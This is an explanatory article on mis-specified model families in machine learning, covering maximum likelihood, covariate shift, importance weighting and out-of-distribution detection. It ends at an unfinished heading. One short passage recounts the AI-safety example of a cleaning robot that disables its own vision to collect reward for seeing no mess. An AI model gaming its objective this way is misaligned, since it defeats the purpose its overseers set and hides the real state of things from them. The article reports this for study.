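# Well-specified and mis-specified models in machine learning

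## What it means for a model family to contain the true distribution

A model family is the set of probability distributions, or of prediction rules, that a learning method can output. The Gaussian distributions (bell curves) form one such family, and the functions that a neural network of fixed shape can compute as its weights vary form another. The true distribution is the distribution that generates the data. A family is well-specified if it contains the true distribution and mis-specified if it does not. *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (Shalizi, 2026) gives these definitions and adds that there are very few situations in which anyone should think a model is well-specified.

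*Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (Fortunati, Gini and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from signal processing. An engineer models some measurements with the family of all Gaussians. If the measurements really follow a Gaussian, one setting of mean and variance reproduces it exactly, and the family is well-specified. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, no setting matches it, so the family is mis-specified. The engineer may not know the true distribution, or may know it and still prefer the Gaussian because the correct calculation would be too slow or need hardware that is too expensive.

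Whether a family is well-specified depends on what it models. Many methods model only the output y for each input x, not the distribution of inputs. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, therefore require only that the family contain the true distribution of outputs given inputs. Suppose that house prices really are a straight-line function of floor area plus Gaussian noise. A straight-line family with Gaussian noise is then well-specified for price given area. If the analyst also models the areas as Gaussian, but the city has one cluster of small flats and another of large houses, the joint model of area and price is mis-specified, even though its model of price given area is still correct. Vuong, in *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, stressed that conditional estimates are robust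 in this way to a wrong model of the conditioning variables. Van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, require even less. They count a family of regression functions as well-specified if it contains the function that gives the true average output for each input, whatever the distribution of the noise.

### Where maximum likelihood ends up

The standard way to pick a member of the family is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter θ that makes the observed data most probable. This is the same as minimising the average log-loss, −ln f_θ(x), which is large when the model assigns low probability to the observed x. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats.

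The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution p and a member f_θ is

D(p ‖ f_θ) = E_p[ln p(x)] − E_p[ln f_θ(x)],

where E_p is the average over data from p. It measures the extra log-loss, on average, that a forecaster pays for predicting with f_θ when p is true, and it is zero only if the two coincide. The parameter θ does not appear in the first term. As independent data accumulate, the average log-likelihood of the sample approaches E_p[ln f_θ(x)], so the θ that maximises the likelihood approaches the θ that minimises the divergence. If the family contains p, that minimum is zero and the method recovers the truth. Otherwise the minimum is positive and the method settles on the best-fitting member, whose parameter statisticians call pseudo-true. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes it as "the actual target of the fitting procedure under misspecification".

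Peter Huber proved the convergence in 1967, Hirotugu Akaike connected it to the KL divergence five years later, and Halbert White developed the theory in the early 1980s. According to Fortunati and colleagues, the result requires independent draws from one distribution, a unique minimum of the divergence in the interior of the parameter space, a log-likelihood that curves properly at that minimum, and some technical regularity. These conditions can fail, and Shalizi, reviewing White's monograph, notes that some forms of mis-specification prevent even this weaker kind of convergence. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives a small example, a family of just two coins with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 of producing a 1. If the true probability is 0.5, both coins fit equally badly. Maximum likelihood picks whichever coin better matches the majority of flips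 so far, and it keeps switching between them indefinitely. The problem disappears if the family also includes every coin in between.

The best-fitting member may or may not have the correct value of the parameter the analyst wants. Fortunati and colleagues describe a case where the data are Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², but the analyst assumes a mean of zero and estimates only the variance. The estimate converges to σ² + μ², so if the true mean and variance are both 1, it converges to 2. In another of their cases, the analyst ignores the correlation between neighbouring measurements, and the estimate of signal power still converges to the true power, with only a loss of precision.

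### A coin fitted to an alternating sequence

Take the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … and fit it with the family of independent coin flips, whose only parameter p is the probability of a 1. After any even number of symbols exactly half are ones, so the average loss is

−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p).

The loss is smallest at p = 0.5, where it equals ln 2, or 0.693 nats per symbol. The minimum is still 0.693 after a million symbols. The correct rule (start with 0, then always write the opposite of the last symbol) gives every symbol probability 1 and has a loss of 0.

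The fitted value correctly matches the proportion of ones, which is half. But in every member of the family, each symbol is independent of the one before it, so none can represent the dependence between successive symbols, which is the only pattern to learn here. If the analyst lets the probability of a 1 depend on the preceding symbol, the larger family contains the correct rule and the average loss falls towards 0.

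The probability of the whole sequence doesn't reveal the fault either, because a fair coin produces every particular sequence of 100 symbols with the same probability, alternating or not. *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020) illustrates this with a sequence of 50 zeros, 50 ones, 50 zeros and so on, and concludes that the analyst has to decide in which respects the data should look typical of the model. One option is the pattern of runs, or unbroken stretches of the same symbol. A hundred alternating symbols contain 100 runs, compared with about 50 for a fair coin.

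The example also separates three errors that a single loss figure would combine. The 0.693 nats are mis-specification error, the error of the best-fitting member, which only a different family can reduce. Estimation error comes from having finitely many data, and more data reduce it. After 101 symbols the sample holds 50 ones, so the fitted p is 0.495, which adds about 0.00005 nats per symbol on the rest of the sequence. Optimisation error arises when the training procedure fails to find the member that best fits the data, and better training reduces it. Stopping at p = 0.6, for example, would add a further 0.02 nats.

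*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) splits the loss of a neural network in much the same way. It adds a term for the noise that even an omniscient predictor would face, and replaces optimisation error with an "inferential" error, the gap between the ideal prediction and the one the algorithm makes. The data in that analysis come from an infinitely wide network, so every network of finite width is mis-specified. Widening the network reduces the error from mis-specification, but a larger model also needs more data. In the bound of *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), estimation error falls in proportion to the number of observations but grows with the amount of information the learned model has to hold.

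When a model generates a sequence one symbol at a time, mistakes can also compound, because each output becomes part of the next input. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) cites a proof that training on log-loss can avoid this compounding entirely when the family is well-specified. The paper also finds a limit to how much any computationally efficient algorithm can reduce the compounding when the family is mis-specified.

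### Realizable and agnostic learning

Learning theory makes a similar distinction between the realizable and agnostic cases of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, its standard framework for classification. In the realizable case, some member of the family makes no errors. The agnostic case drops this assumption, and the learner aims to do almost as well as the best member. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) calls the agnostic setup often more realistic. Realizability is a stronger condition than being well-specified, as van Erven and colleagues point out. When labels are noisy, even the true rule makes mistakes, so a family that contains it is well-specified but not realizable.

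The theory bounds excess risk, which is the fitted model's average loss minus that of the best model in the family on the same distribution. With n examples, excess risk typically shrinks like 1/n in the realizable case and like 1/√n in the agnostic case, so halving it takes twice as much data in the realizable case and four times as much in the agnostic case. These are worst-case rates over all distributions. They assume independent examples from the distribution the model will be tested on, a loss that counts mistakes, and a family of finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way.

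The change from one rate to the other is gradual. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a learner whose excess risk, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most a constant times

√(L\*(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n,

where L\* is the error rate of the best member. No learner can improve on this in the worst case except in the constant. Leave out the constant and the δ terms, and take d = 10 and n = 10,000. The bound is then 0.001 if the best member is perfect, about 0.004 if it errs on 1% of cases and about 0.017 if it errs on 25%. The constant itself runs to hundreds of millions, so the formula describes how error scales and is no use for predicting an actual error rate. It also makes no difference to the formula whether L\* comes from noisy labels or from a family that lacks the right rule.

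Mis-specification need not slow learning. Van Erven and colleagues report that under squared loss or log-loss, a mis-specified family still allows the 1/n rate if it is not too large and is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Rates also differ between one fixed distribution and the worst case. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) sorts infinite families into three classes by their rates for a fixed distribution, and in the least favourable class learning can be arbitrarily slow.

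A fast rate describes the distance to the best member of the family. This distance, the excess risk, does not include mis-specification error. The coin with p = 0.495 has an excess risk of 0.00005 nats and a loss of 0.693 nats.

### Overfitting, under-specification and wrong objectives

Overfitting is a form of estimation error in which the family is too flexible for the amount of data, so the fit follows the noise. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt distinguishes it from mis-specification using the example of a straight line fitted to a curve. Suppose the true relation is y = x², with no noise and unlimited data. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line by squared error is y = x − 0.17. For inputs between 2 and 3, it is y = 5x − 6.17. At x = 3, the line from the 0-to-1 data predicts 2.83, but the true value is 9. This error is not overfitting, because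 the data contain no noise. The best line depends on where the inputs lie, and more data from the same range will not change it.

Under-specification occurs when many members of a model family fit the training data equally well but differ elsewhere. Suppose two inputs were always equal during training and only one of them matters. Any split of the weight between them fits perfectly. The family is well-specified because it contains the true rule, but the training data cannot distinguish that rule from the others that fit. These rules will give different predictions once the two inputs differ.

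AI safety writers often also use "misspecification" for a different fault, a wrongly chosen objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a cleaning robot that earns reward whenever it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision. Such an objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. The paper puts insufficiently expressive models in a separate category, where the objective is correct and the system would behave well if its beliefs were accurate.

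### Distribution shift and the 2016 framing

A model is trained on data from a source distribution and used on data from a target distribution. Under covariate shift, the two have different distributions of inputs but the same distribution of outputs given inputs. For example, the inputs might lie between 0 and 1 in training and between 2 and 3 in use, with y = x² in both cases. A model family that contains this curve has one member that is best on both ranges, while the best straight line is different for each.

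Amodei and colleagues listed this problem among five research problems about accidents in AI safety. They wanted a system that often performs well on the target distribution and that knows when it is performing badly. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean speech misclassify noisy speech with high confidence.

The first group they reviewed contained three remedies. Importance weighting weights each training example by how many times more likely its input is under the target distribution than under the source. The second remedy assumes a well-specified family, so that only estimation error remains. The third models how the data arise and assumes that some other part of that model stays fixed. They observed that all three "rely relatively strongly on having a well-specified model family". That claim is too strong for importance weighting, which needs good models of the two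 input distributions but does not need the family of predictors to contain the truth. Ge and colleagues found weighting useful precisely when that family is mis-specified.

Amodei and colleagues thought that very expressive families might ease the difficulty, but argued that even the family of all Turing machines would leave some of it. They then discussed methods that specify only part of a model. They were concerned about silent failure, in which a model makes a large error with high stated confidence and triggers no alarm. For example, a medical classifier may give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that no doctor looks at the case. A safety check that depends on a trained model, such as a robot's judgement that its route is clear, can fail in the same way.

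## Prediction when the inputs change

If a model family contains the true distribution of outputs given inputs, the same member is best whatever inputs arrive. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of course slides on covariate shift, derive this from the KL divergence. Take a single input x and compare the true parameter θ\* with some other parameter θ. The expected log-loss of θ exceeds that of θ\* by

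E[ln p_θ\*(Y | x)] − E[ln p_θ(Y | x)] = D(p_θ\*(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x)),

which is never negative. Since θ\* does at least as well at every input, it does at least as well on average over any distribution of inputs. Moving from source to target changes how much each input counts in the average, but θ\* still has the lowest loss.

A mis-specified family usually has no member that is best at every input. For example, one member might fit well where x is small and another where x is large. The best member overall is a compromise that depends on how often each input occurs, so it can change when those frequencies change.

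Some mis-specified families are exceptions because they are wrong only about something that doesn't affect the fit, such as the shape of the noise. If the true average output is a straight-line function of the input, that line minimises squared error at every input, so least squares converges to it under any input distribution with some spread.

### A line fitted to a quadratic

For the earlier noiseless curve y = x², the best-fitting line on inputs spread evenly over [0, 1] is y = x − 1/6. Its slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x, both 1/12, and it passes through the average point (1/2, 1/3). Its mean squared error is 1/180, or about 0.006. Over [1, 2] the curve is steeper and the best line is y = 3x − 13/6, with the same error.

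The line fitted on [0, 1] does badly on [1, 2], where its mean squared error is 241/180, or about 1.34. The analyst cannot detect this from the source data, because a test set held back from [0, 1] also gives an error of 1/180.

The problem is milder but remains when the source includes the target. Suppose the training inputs cover [0, 2] and the model will be used only on inputs in [1, 2]. The best line over [0, 2] is y = 2x − 2/3, and its error on the target is 16/180, sixteen times the error of the best line for [1, 2], although half of the training data come from that range.

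| Fitted model | Training inputs | Error on [0, 1] | Error on [1, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| x − 1/6 | [0, 1] | 1/180 | 241/180 |
| 3x − 13/6 | [1, 2] | 241/180 | 1/180 |
| 2x − 2/3 | [0, 2] | 16/180 | 16/180 |
| x² (after adding an x² term) | any of the three | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the family includes an x² term, which makes it well-specified. Least squares then finds the true curve from any of the three ranges, so its predictions are also right on the other two.

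### Importance weighting

Importance weighting keeps the wrong family and changes the fit. With weights equal to the density ratio w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x) of target to source, the weighted average loss on source data has the same expected value as the loss on the target:

E_T[loss] = E_S[w(x) · loss].

The formula needs only the input densities because, under covariate shift, the distribution of outputs given inputs is the same in the source and the target, so it cancels. If that distribution has changed too, these weights no longer correct the loss. A family that was well-specified for the source doesn't help either, because the source outputs no longer follow the same distribution given inputs as the target outputs.

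In the quadratic example with source [0, 2] and target [1, 2], the weight is 2 for inputs above 1 and 0 for those below. The weighted fit, which depends only on the upper half of the data, is y = 3x − 13/6, and it brings the target error back down to 1/180. With source [0, 1] and target [1, 2], weighting cannot help, because the source has no examples in the target range and the ratio there is infinite.

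In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), Hidetoshi Shimodaira worked out when to use the weights. He had in mind sample surveys and designed experiments, where the observed inputs differ from those in the population. He showed that, in the limit of large samples, the density ratio is the best weight function if the family is mis-specified, and equal weights are best if it is well-specified. At moderate sample sizes, the best choice lies between the two. He proposed choosing the weights by an information criterion that estimates the expected loss, and tried the method on polynomial regression.

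If the quadratic example includes noise, whether weighting helps depends on the sample size. Let the noise have variance s², and measure error against the true curve. With n examples from [0, 2], the expected target error of the fitted line is roughly 16/180 + 2s²/n without weights and 1/180 + 4s²/n with them. The 2 is the number of coefficients, and it doubles because weighting discards half of the data. If s² is 10, the two errors are equal at about 240 examples. Below that, the unweighted line is better (0.29 against 0.41 with 100 examples), and above it the weighted line is better (0.05 against 0.11 with 1,000). If the model family also has an x² term, the errors are about 3s²/n without weights and 6s²/n with them, so weighting increases the error at every sample size.

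The analyst rarely knows the weights and has to estimate them, usually from unlabelled target inputs. Feng and Tian review several methods. One estimates the two densities separately and divides one by the other, which inflates errors wherever the source density is small. Another counts source and target points in a small ball around each input. If the true ratio varies smoothly, with a bounded slope, the error shrinks roughly like n^(−1/(d+2)) in d dimensions, so halving it in ten dimensions takes about 4,000 times as much data. A third method, kernel mean matching, skips the densities and chooses weights to make the weighted averages of many features of the source inputs match the averages for the target inputs. Feng and Tian show that, whatever the method, the guarantee for the fitted model gets worse in proportion to the average error in the weights.

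### The cost of shift in a well-specified family

Shimodaira's results left two questions open. They concerned the limit of large samples, and they compared maximum likelihood only with weighted versions of itself, so some quite different algorithm might have done better. Ge and colleagues answered both for well-specified parametric families. They fitted the model by ordinary maximum likelihood on n source examples, with no weights and no target data, and proved that with high probability its excess risk on the target is at most a constant times

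Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n,

apart from a logarithmic factor. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the source and target. Each records how sharply the average log-loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values, and so how much the inputs reveal about each parameter. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The formula follows from a short calculation. With plenty of data, the error v in the fitted parameters has a covariance of about I_S⁻¹/n, and it raises the average loss on the target by about ½ vᵀI_T v. Averaging this increase over the distribution of v gives Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(2n). If source and target are the same, the matrices cancel and the trace is d, the number of parameters.

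Ge and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better. For any method, some true parameter within a given region makes the expected excess risk at least Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n), once n is large enough. This holds even for methods designed with full knowledge of both input distributions, so for a well-specified family, knowing the target in advance can improve on plain maximum likelihood by at most a constant or logarithmic factor. Both results assume that the log-likelihood is smooth and that the source data carry some information about every parameter. The upper bound also requires the fit to have a single best solution, although they relaxed this requirement in one of their examples.

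Linear regression makes the formula concrete. Let the source inputs follow a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and let the target inputs follow a Gaussian with mean α and variance σ² in every direction. With noise of variance 1, the trace is

‖α‖² + σ²d.

When d = 10 and σ = 1, the trace is 10 if the means coincide and 110 if they are 10 units apart, so the same accuracy takes eleven times as much data in the second case. The guarantee also requires a sample size of at least order d³ for a shift this large, compared with order d for a small one.

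Importance weighting would not work here. The ratio of the two densities is unbounded, and the average squared weight under the source is e^(‖α‖²), which for this shift is e¹⁰⁰. Almost all of the total weight would fall on a few very unusual examples, if the sample contained any. Maximum likelihood still works because a straight line learned around the origin is also the right line 10 units away.

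A shift in the inputs can increase prediction error even when it has no effect on the outputs. In the paper's logistic regression example, the target inputs move a distance r in a direction that doesn't affect the label, yet the trace grows from about d to about d + r². Because the fitting procedure does not fix the coefficient in this direction at its true value of zero, it estimates a small non-zero value, and the shift multiplies that error.

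Ge and colleagues consider the well-specified case relevant because they expect large models to come close to it. For mis-specified families, they proved that plain maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong member while the weighted version converges to the right one. Their guarantee for the weighted version has the form Tr(G_w H_w⁻¹)/n. Here H_w measures the curvature of the loss on the target, and G_w measures the variability of its gradient, with every weight squared. The guarantee requires an upper limit on the density ratio, which maximum likelihood in a well-specified family does not need. When the family is well-specified, the trace is never smaller than Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹), the corresponding trace for plain maximum likelihood. In the quadratic example, the weighted fit gives 6s²/n and the plain one 3s²/n. Ge and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for weighting only for specially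 constructed distributions and families, so the evidence that weighting is the best possible method is also weaker.

### What well-specification leaves unsolved

A reader who commented on Steinhardt's essay about mis-specification objected that predictions can also fail in new settings when the family is well-specified but there is too little data. The trace formula supports this. Suppose a linear model predicts house prices from ten unrelated features, including ceiling height. The source data all come from similar new flats, where ceiling height has a variance of 0.0001 square metres (a standard deviation of one centimetre). In the target data, which include converted warehouses, its variance is 1 square metre. Ceiling height therefore contributes 1/0.0001, or 10,000, to the trace. If the other nine features have the same variance in both datasets, they contribute 1 each, so the trace rises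 from 10 to 10,009 and the same accuracy requires about a thousand times as much data.

In this example, the family contains the truth, and the badly estimated coefficient does almost no harm to predictions on the source because ceiling heights there hardly vary. If they did not vary at all, I_S would have no inverse and no amount of source data would determine the coefficient. This is under-specification, and adding members to the family cannot solve it. Solving it requires data from buildings with different ceiling heights, or a reliable reason from outside the data to set the coefficient's value.

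Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, studied reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces (RKHSs), which can have infinitely many parameters. An RKHS is a family of functions with a norm that is typically larger for rougher functions. They assumed that the true function belongs to the family and that no input is more than B times as likely under the target as under the source. They compared two ways of fitting without weights. Constrained least squares picks the function with the smallest training error among those whose norm is below a fixed limit. Kernel ridge regression minimizes the training error plus a penalty of λ times the squared norm.

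Without shift, both methods learn at the best possible rate. Under shift, constrained least squares can fall short of it, even when the limit on the norm equals the norm of the true function. The method fits the data as closely as possible on source inputs, and the resulting function can be far from the true one on target inputs. Kernel ridge regression remains optimal up to logarithmic factors if λ is chosen well. Part of its error grows like λB, so λ should shrink as B grows, which allows functions much rougher than the true one. The analyst needs to know only B, not the whole density ratio. If the ratio has no upper limit but its average square is finite, Ma and colleagues recommend weighting the data, with the largest weights cut off.

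This is consistent with the optimality of maximum likelihood in a parametric family. Ge and colleagues hold the number of parameters fixed and let the sample grow large relative to it, whereas an RKHS can have infinitely many directions, and at any sample size the data leave some of them almost undetermined. A well-specified family contains the right function, but it still matters how the method chooses among functions that fit the source data about equally well.

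Flexible families can also be mis-specified. For example, a family of smooth functions does not contain a function with a jump. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) analyses kernel ridge regression in the mis-specified case. It proves that as the data grow, the fit approaches the best approximation in the family, and that the weights determine which approximation is best. As with the straight line, equal weights give the best approximation for the source, and density-ratio weights give the best one for the target. If the family contains the true function, the fit approaches that function whatever the weights. Cutting off the largest weights at a well-chosen threshold can speed up convergence.

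A larger model family usually leaves less for the weights to correct, because its best approximations for source and target are both close to the truth and therefore to each other. Gogolashvili and colleagues suggest that this is why over-parameterised models, which have more parameters than training examples, often perform better under shift. They also describe experiments from 2019 in which Byrd and Lipton weighted classes differently when training deep networks. The weights affected the network early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the classes. A network that already classifies every training example correctly has little left to trade off between examples, whatever their weights. It may still be wrong on inputs it has not seen, so the fading effect does not show that the network is well-specified.

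### How shift amplifies mis-specification error

In the quadratic example no line is good everywhere, so the choice of line must depend on the target. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, studied a case that ought to be easier, where the family does not contain the true function but has a member within ε of it at every input. That member's squared error is at most ε² on any target. They showed that least squares, even with unlimited data, can choose another member whose target error is almost Cε², where C is the largest value of the density ratio. They call this misspecification amplification.

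Their construction needs only two functions. Let ε = 0.05 and C = 100, and let the target inputs all fall in a region that makes up 1% of the source. The first function is wrong by 0.05 everywhere. The second is exactly right on 99% of the source and wrong by 0.5 in the remaining region. Both have a mean squared error of 0.0025 on the source, so a tiny adjustment can make least squares prefer the second. On the target, the first function still has an error of 0.0025, but the second has an error of 0.25, a hundred times larger. Shift also increases the estimation error by a factor of up to C, but that error shrinks as data accumulate, while the 0.25 remains.

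Importance weighting would pick the right function here, but only if the analyst knows the target. Amortila and colleagues assumed that she knows nothing about it beyond the limit C, and designed a method called disagreement-based regression. It compares each candidate f with every rival g, but only on inputs where their predictions differ by at least a threshold τ, and it selects the candidate whose worst comparison is least bad:

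minimise over f the maximum over g of the average of 1{|f(x) − g(x)| ≥ τ} · [(f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)²].

In the example, suppose τ is 3ε, or 0.15. On most of the source the two functions differ by only 0.05, so the method ignores these inputs, and the second function's perfect fit there does not help it. In the small region they differ by 0.45 or more, so the method compares them there and rejects the second function. In general, the method's target error is at most 17ε² plus an estimation error that shrinks like C/n. The first term does not depend on C, however large the shift.

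The guarantee has practical limits. Because of the factor of 17, the method improves on the worst case for least squares only when C is above 17. A variant lowers the factor to 10 but learns more slowly. The proof covers finite families. Amortila and colleagues also say that the method does not appear computationally tractable, because the threshold makes the optimisation problem neither smooth nor convex. More fundamentally, the result requires the family to have a member that is close to the truth at every input. If the family is close only on average over the source, it might contain only the second function, and a method that has to choose from the family could not then avoid the larger error.

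Reinforcement learning inherently creates this kind of shift. An agent learns which actions earn reward, and in the offline version it learns from a fixed record of earlier actions. Many algorithms estimate a value function, which gives the total future reward to expect after each action in each state. They fit this function by regression, where the target for each recorded step is the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state. But an agent that acts on the fitted values makes different choices from those in the record, so it reaches states that the record seldom contains.

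Suppose that the best approximation to each of these regressions has error at most ε at every state and action, and that no policy under consideration visits any state-action pair more than C times as often as it occurs in the record. Even with unlimited data, a standard offline algorithm is then guaranteed only to come within order ε√C/(1 − γ) of the best policy's reward, where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. Amortila and colleagues reduced this bound to order ε/(1 − γ) by replacing the ordinary regression step with their own. With C = 100, their bound is ten times smaller, apart from constants.

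This improvement depends on what the record covers. A weaker condition limits only how much a candidate value function's average squared error can grow between the record and the states that a policy visits. Earlier lower bounds imply that no algorithm can avoid amplification under this condition alone. The same division appears in online reinforcement learning, where the agent collects its own data. There, the modified regression avoids amplification if a single distribution of states and actions could cover everything the candidate policies do. Under several weaker conditions, no algorithm can avoid it with a reasonable amount of data. If there are few enough states, an algorithm can avoid the problem by estimating each one separately. This makes the family well-specified, but the amount of data needed grows with the number of states.

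These theorems all concern worst cases. Amortila and colleagues ran no experiments and did not establish how common or serious amplification is in practice.

In active learning, the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled, so it controls the source distribution and can itself create a shift. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* extends the analysis of amplification to this setting.

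The main theorem of this 2025 paper bounds the target error in terms of two properties of the chosen inputs. The inputs should be representative of the target, which reduces the shift, and "de-amplifying", meaning they can counteract the bias from mis-specification.

The quadratic example shows why the second property matters. Suppose the target is [1, 2], the family is straight lines, and the learner can label only two inputs. If the family were well-specified and the labels noisy, the endpoints, 1 and 2, would be the best inputs to label because they give the most precise estimate of the slope. For y = x² without noise, labeling the endpoints gives the line y = 3x − 2, with a target error of 6/180. Labeling inputs at about 1.21 and 1.79 instead gives y = 3x − 13/6, the best line for the whole range, with an error of 1/180.

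## Recognising unfamiliar inputs with density models

A model that predicts badly on unfamiliar inputs does less harm if the system can recognise those inputs and pass them to a person. One way to recognise them is to fit a family of distributions to the training inputs, compute the fitted density p_θ(x) of each new input x, and flag the input as out-of-distribution if this density is below a threshold. Christopher Bishop described this method for neural networks in 1994. Papers on the subject usually call the density of an input its likelihood.

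Unlike prediction, detecting unfamiliar inputs with a density model depends on modelling the inputs correctly. In the earlier house-price example, if the analyst wrongly models floor areas as Gaussian, her price predictions can still be trustworthy while her flags for unfamiliar houses are useless.

### What a correct density provides

If the fitted density is the true density, p, the analyst can calculate in advance what share of ordinary inputs the method will flag (the false-alarm rate). For example, if the inputs follow a standard Gaussian, flagging everything more than 1.96 from the mean gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

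A practitioner can fix the false-positive rate, the share of source inputs wrongly flagged as out-of-distribution, without a correct density. She computes p_θ(x) for held-out source inputs and sets the threshold so that 5% of these values fall below it. The method will then flag about 5% of later source inputs, even if p_θ is badly wrong. A mis-specified family mainly risks reducing the method's power, the share of out-of-distribution inputs that it flags.

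A test's power to detect unfamiliar inputs depends on the distribution q they come from. If the analyst knows both q and the distribution p of familiar inputs, the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 shows that flagging the inputs with the smallest ratio p(x)/q(x) gives the greatest power of any test with the same false-alarm rate. Flagging low values of p(x) alone amounts to assuming that q is uniform, an interpretation that Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, trace to Bishop.

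That assumption can lead to poor detection even when p is exactly right. Suppose p is the standard Gaussian and the unfamiliar inputs follow a narrower Gaussian, also centred at zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the ratio test flags everything within 0.063 of zero and catches 47% of the unfamiliar inputs. The low-density test flags everything more than 1.96 from zero and catches practically none of them.

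### A Gaussian fitted to two clusters

A density model from a mis-specified family can miss unfamiliar inputs that the correct density would easily identify. Song, Song and Ermon (2019) give a one-dimensional example in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*. Half of the data come from a Gaussian with mean −1 and half from a Gaussian with mean 1, each with variance 0.01. A single Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood has the mean and variance of the whole sample, which are 0 and 1.01.

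| Input x | True density | Fitted density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 10⁻²¹ | 0.40 |
| −1 or 1 | 2.0 | 0.24 |
| −2 or 2 | about 4 × 10⁻²² | 0.05 |

The fitted model assigns its highest density to x = 0, although the true distribution almost never produces a value near it. Any density threshold low enough to accept the two clusters also accepts the gap between them. If the analyst sets the threshold on held-out data for a false-alarm rate of 5%, the method flags only inputs further than about 1.16 from zero, so it achieves the intended rate but never flags anything in the gap.

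Maximum likelihood selects this Gaussian because it averages the log-loss over the data. Low density at the clusters raises that average sharply, while density in the gap raises it only by reducing the density elsewhere. The average log-loss on a held-out sample is 1.42 nats. The lowest achievable value, the entropy of the true distribution, is −0.19 nats (it can be negative for a density), so the mis-specification error is 1.61 nats. The held-out loss would not reveal this error to the analyst because she doesn't know the entropy, and as Song and colleagues point out, without it she cannot tell whether the KL divergence is close to zero. If she fits a mixture of two Gaussians instead, the family contains the true distribution and the method flags x = 0.

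### Photographs and house numbers

The example was meant to explain a surprising result about images that Eric Nalisnick and others reported in 2018. Neural density models often gave higher likelihoods to images from an unrelated dataset than to images like those they were trained on. Song and colleagues reproduced this with several models, including RealNVP, which is a normalizing flow. A normalizing flow is a network that reversibly transforms each image into a vector with a simple Gaussian density, which makes it possible to calculate the image's density exactly. They trained RealNVP on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on other CIFAR-10 images and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

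The log-loss figures here are in bits per dimension, and a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The model scored 3.48 on CIFAR-10 and 2.44 on SVHN. An image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap of 1.04 bits per dimension comes to about 3,200 bits over a whole image. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, scored 2.92 on clothing and 1.74 on handwritten digits.

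Researchers usually summarise detection performance with the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With low likelihood as the score, the CIFAR-10 model had an AUC of only 0.07 on house numbers, but 0.87 on rotated CIFAR-10 images.

One fix is a two-sided test, which flags unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones. It would catch x = 0 in the two-cluster example, and it raised the AUC on house numbers to 0.86. Song and colleagues then trained a second model on SVHN and adjusted the randomness of its samples until their likelihoods under the CIFAR-10 model were near the middle of the range for real CIFAR-10 images. The two-sided test could not reliably separate these samples from real CIFAR-10 images, even though they looked nothing like them.

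Song and colleagues proposed a remedy based on batch normalisation, a step in many networks that subtracts a mean from each internal value and divides by a standard deviation. During training, both statistics come from the current batch of images. After training, the network normally uses fixed values collected over the whole training set, but Song and colleagues kept using the current batch's statistics. The score for CIFAR-10 rose only from 3.48 to 3.51 bits per dimension, while the score for SVHN rose from 2.44 to 11.10.

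A small two-dimensional model trained on two clusters illustrates the mechanism. Its unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, more narrowly than the training data. Dividing them by their own standard deviation stretches them, and their average log-density falls from −1.92 to −2.38. This is still higher than the training data's average of −2.84, so only the fall shows that the batch is unfamiliar. The detector therefore scores each image by how much its likelihood changes when the share of test images in its batch rises from 10% to 90%, with training images making up the rest. Its AUC was 1.00 to two decimal places on SVHN and 0.98 on ImageNet, a broader collection of photographs.

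This works only if unfamiliar images arrive together. When test images made up 15% of the batch, the AUC for RealNVP fell to 0.92 on SVHN and 0.74 on ImageNet. For PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image one pixel at a time, it fell to 0.76 and 0.62. Even in these batches, all the test images came from the same unfamiliar dataset. A hospital that receives one strange scan among hundreds of ordinary ones would gain little, because a single image barely changes the statistics of its batch. The method also doesn't correct the model's wrong density.

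### Typical sets or a wrong density

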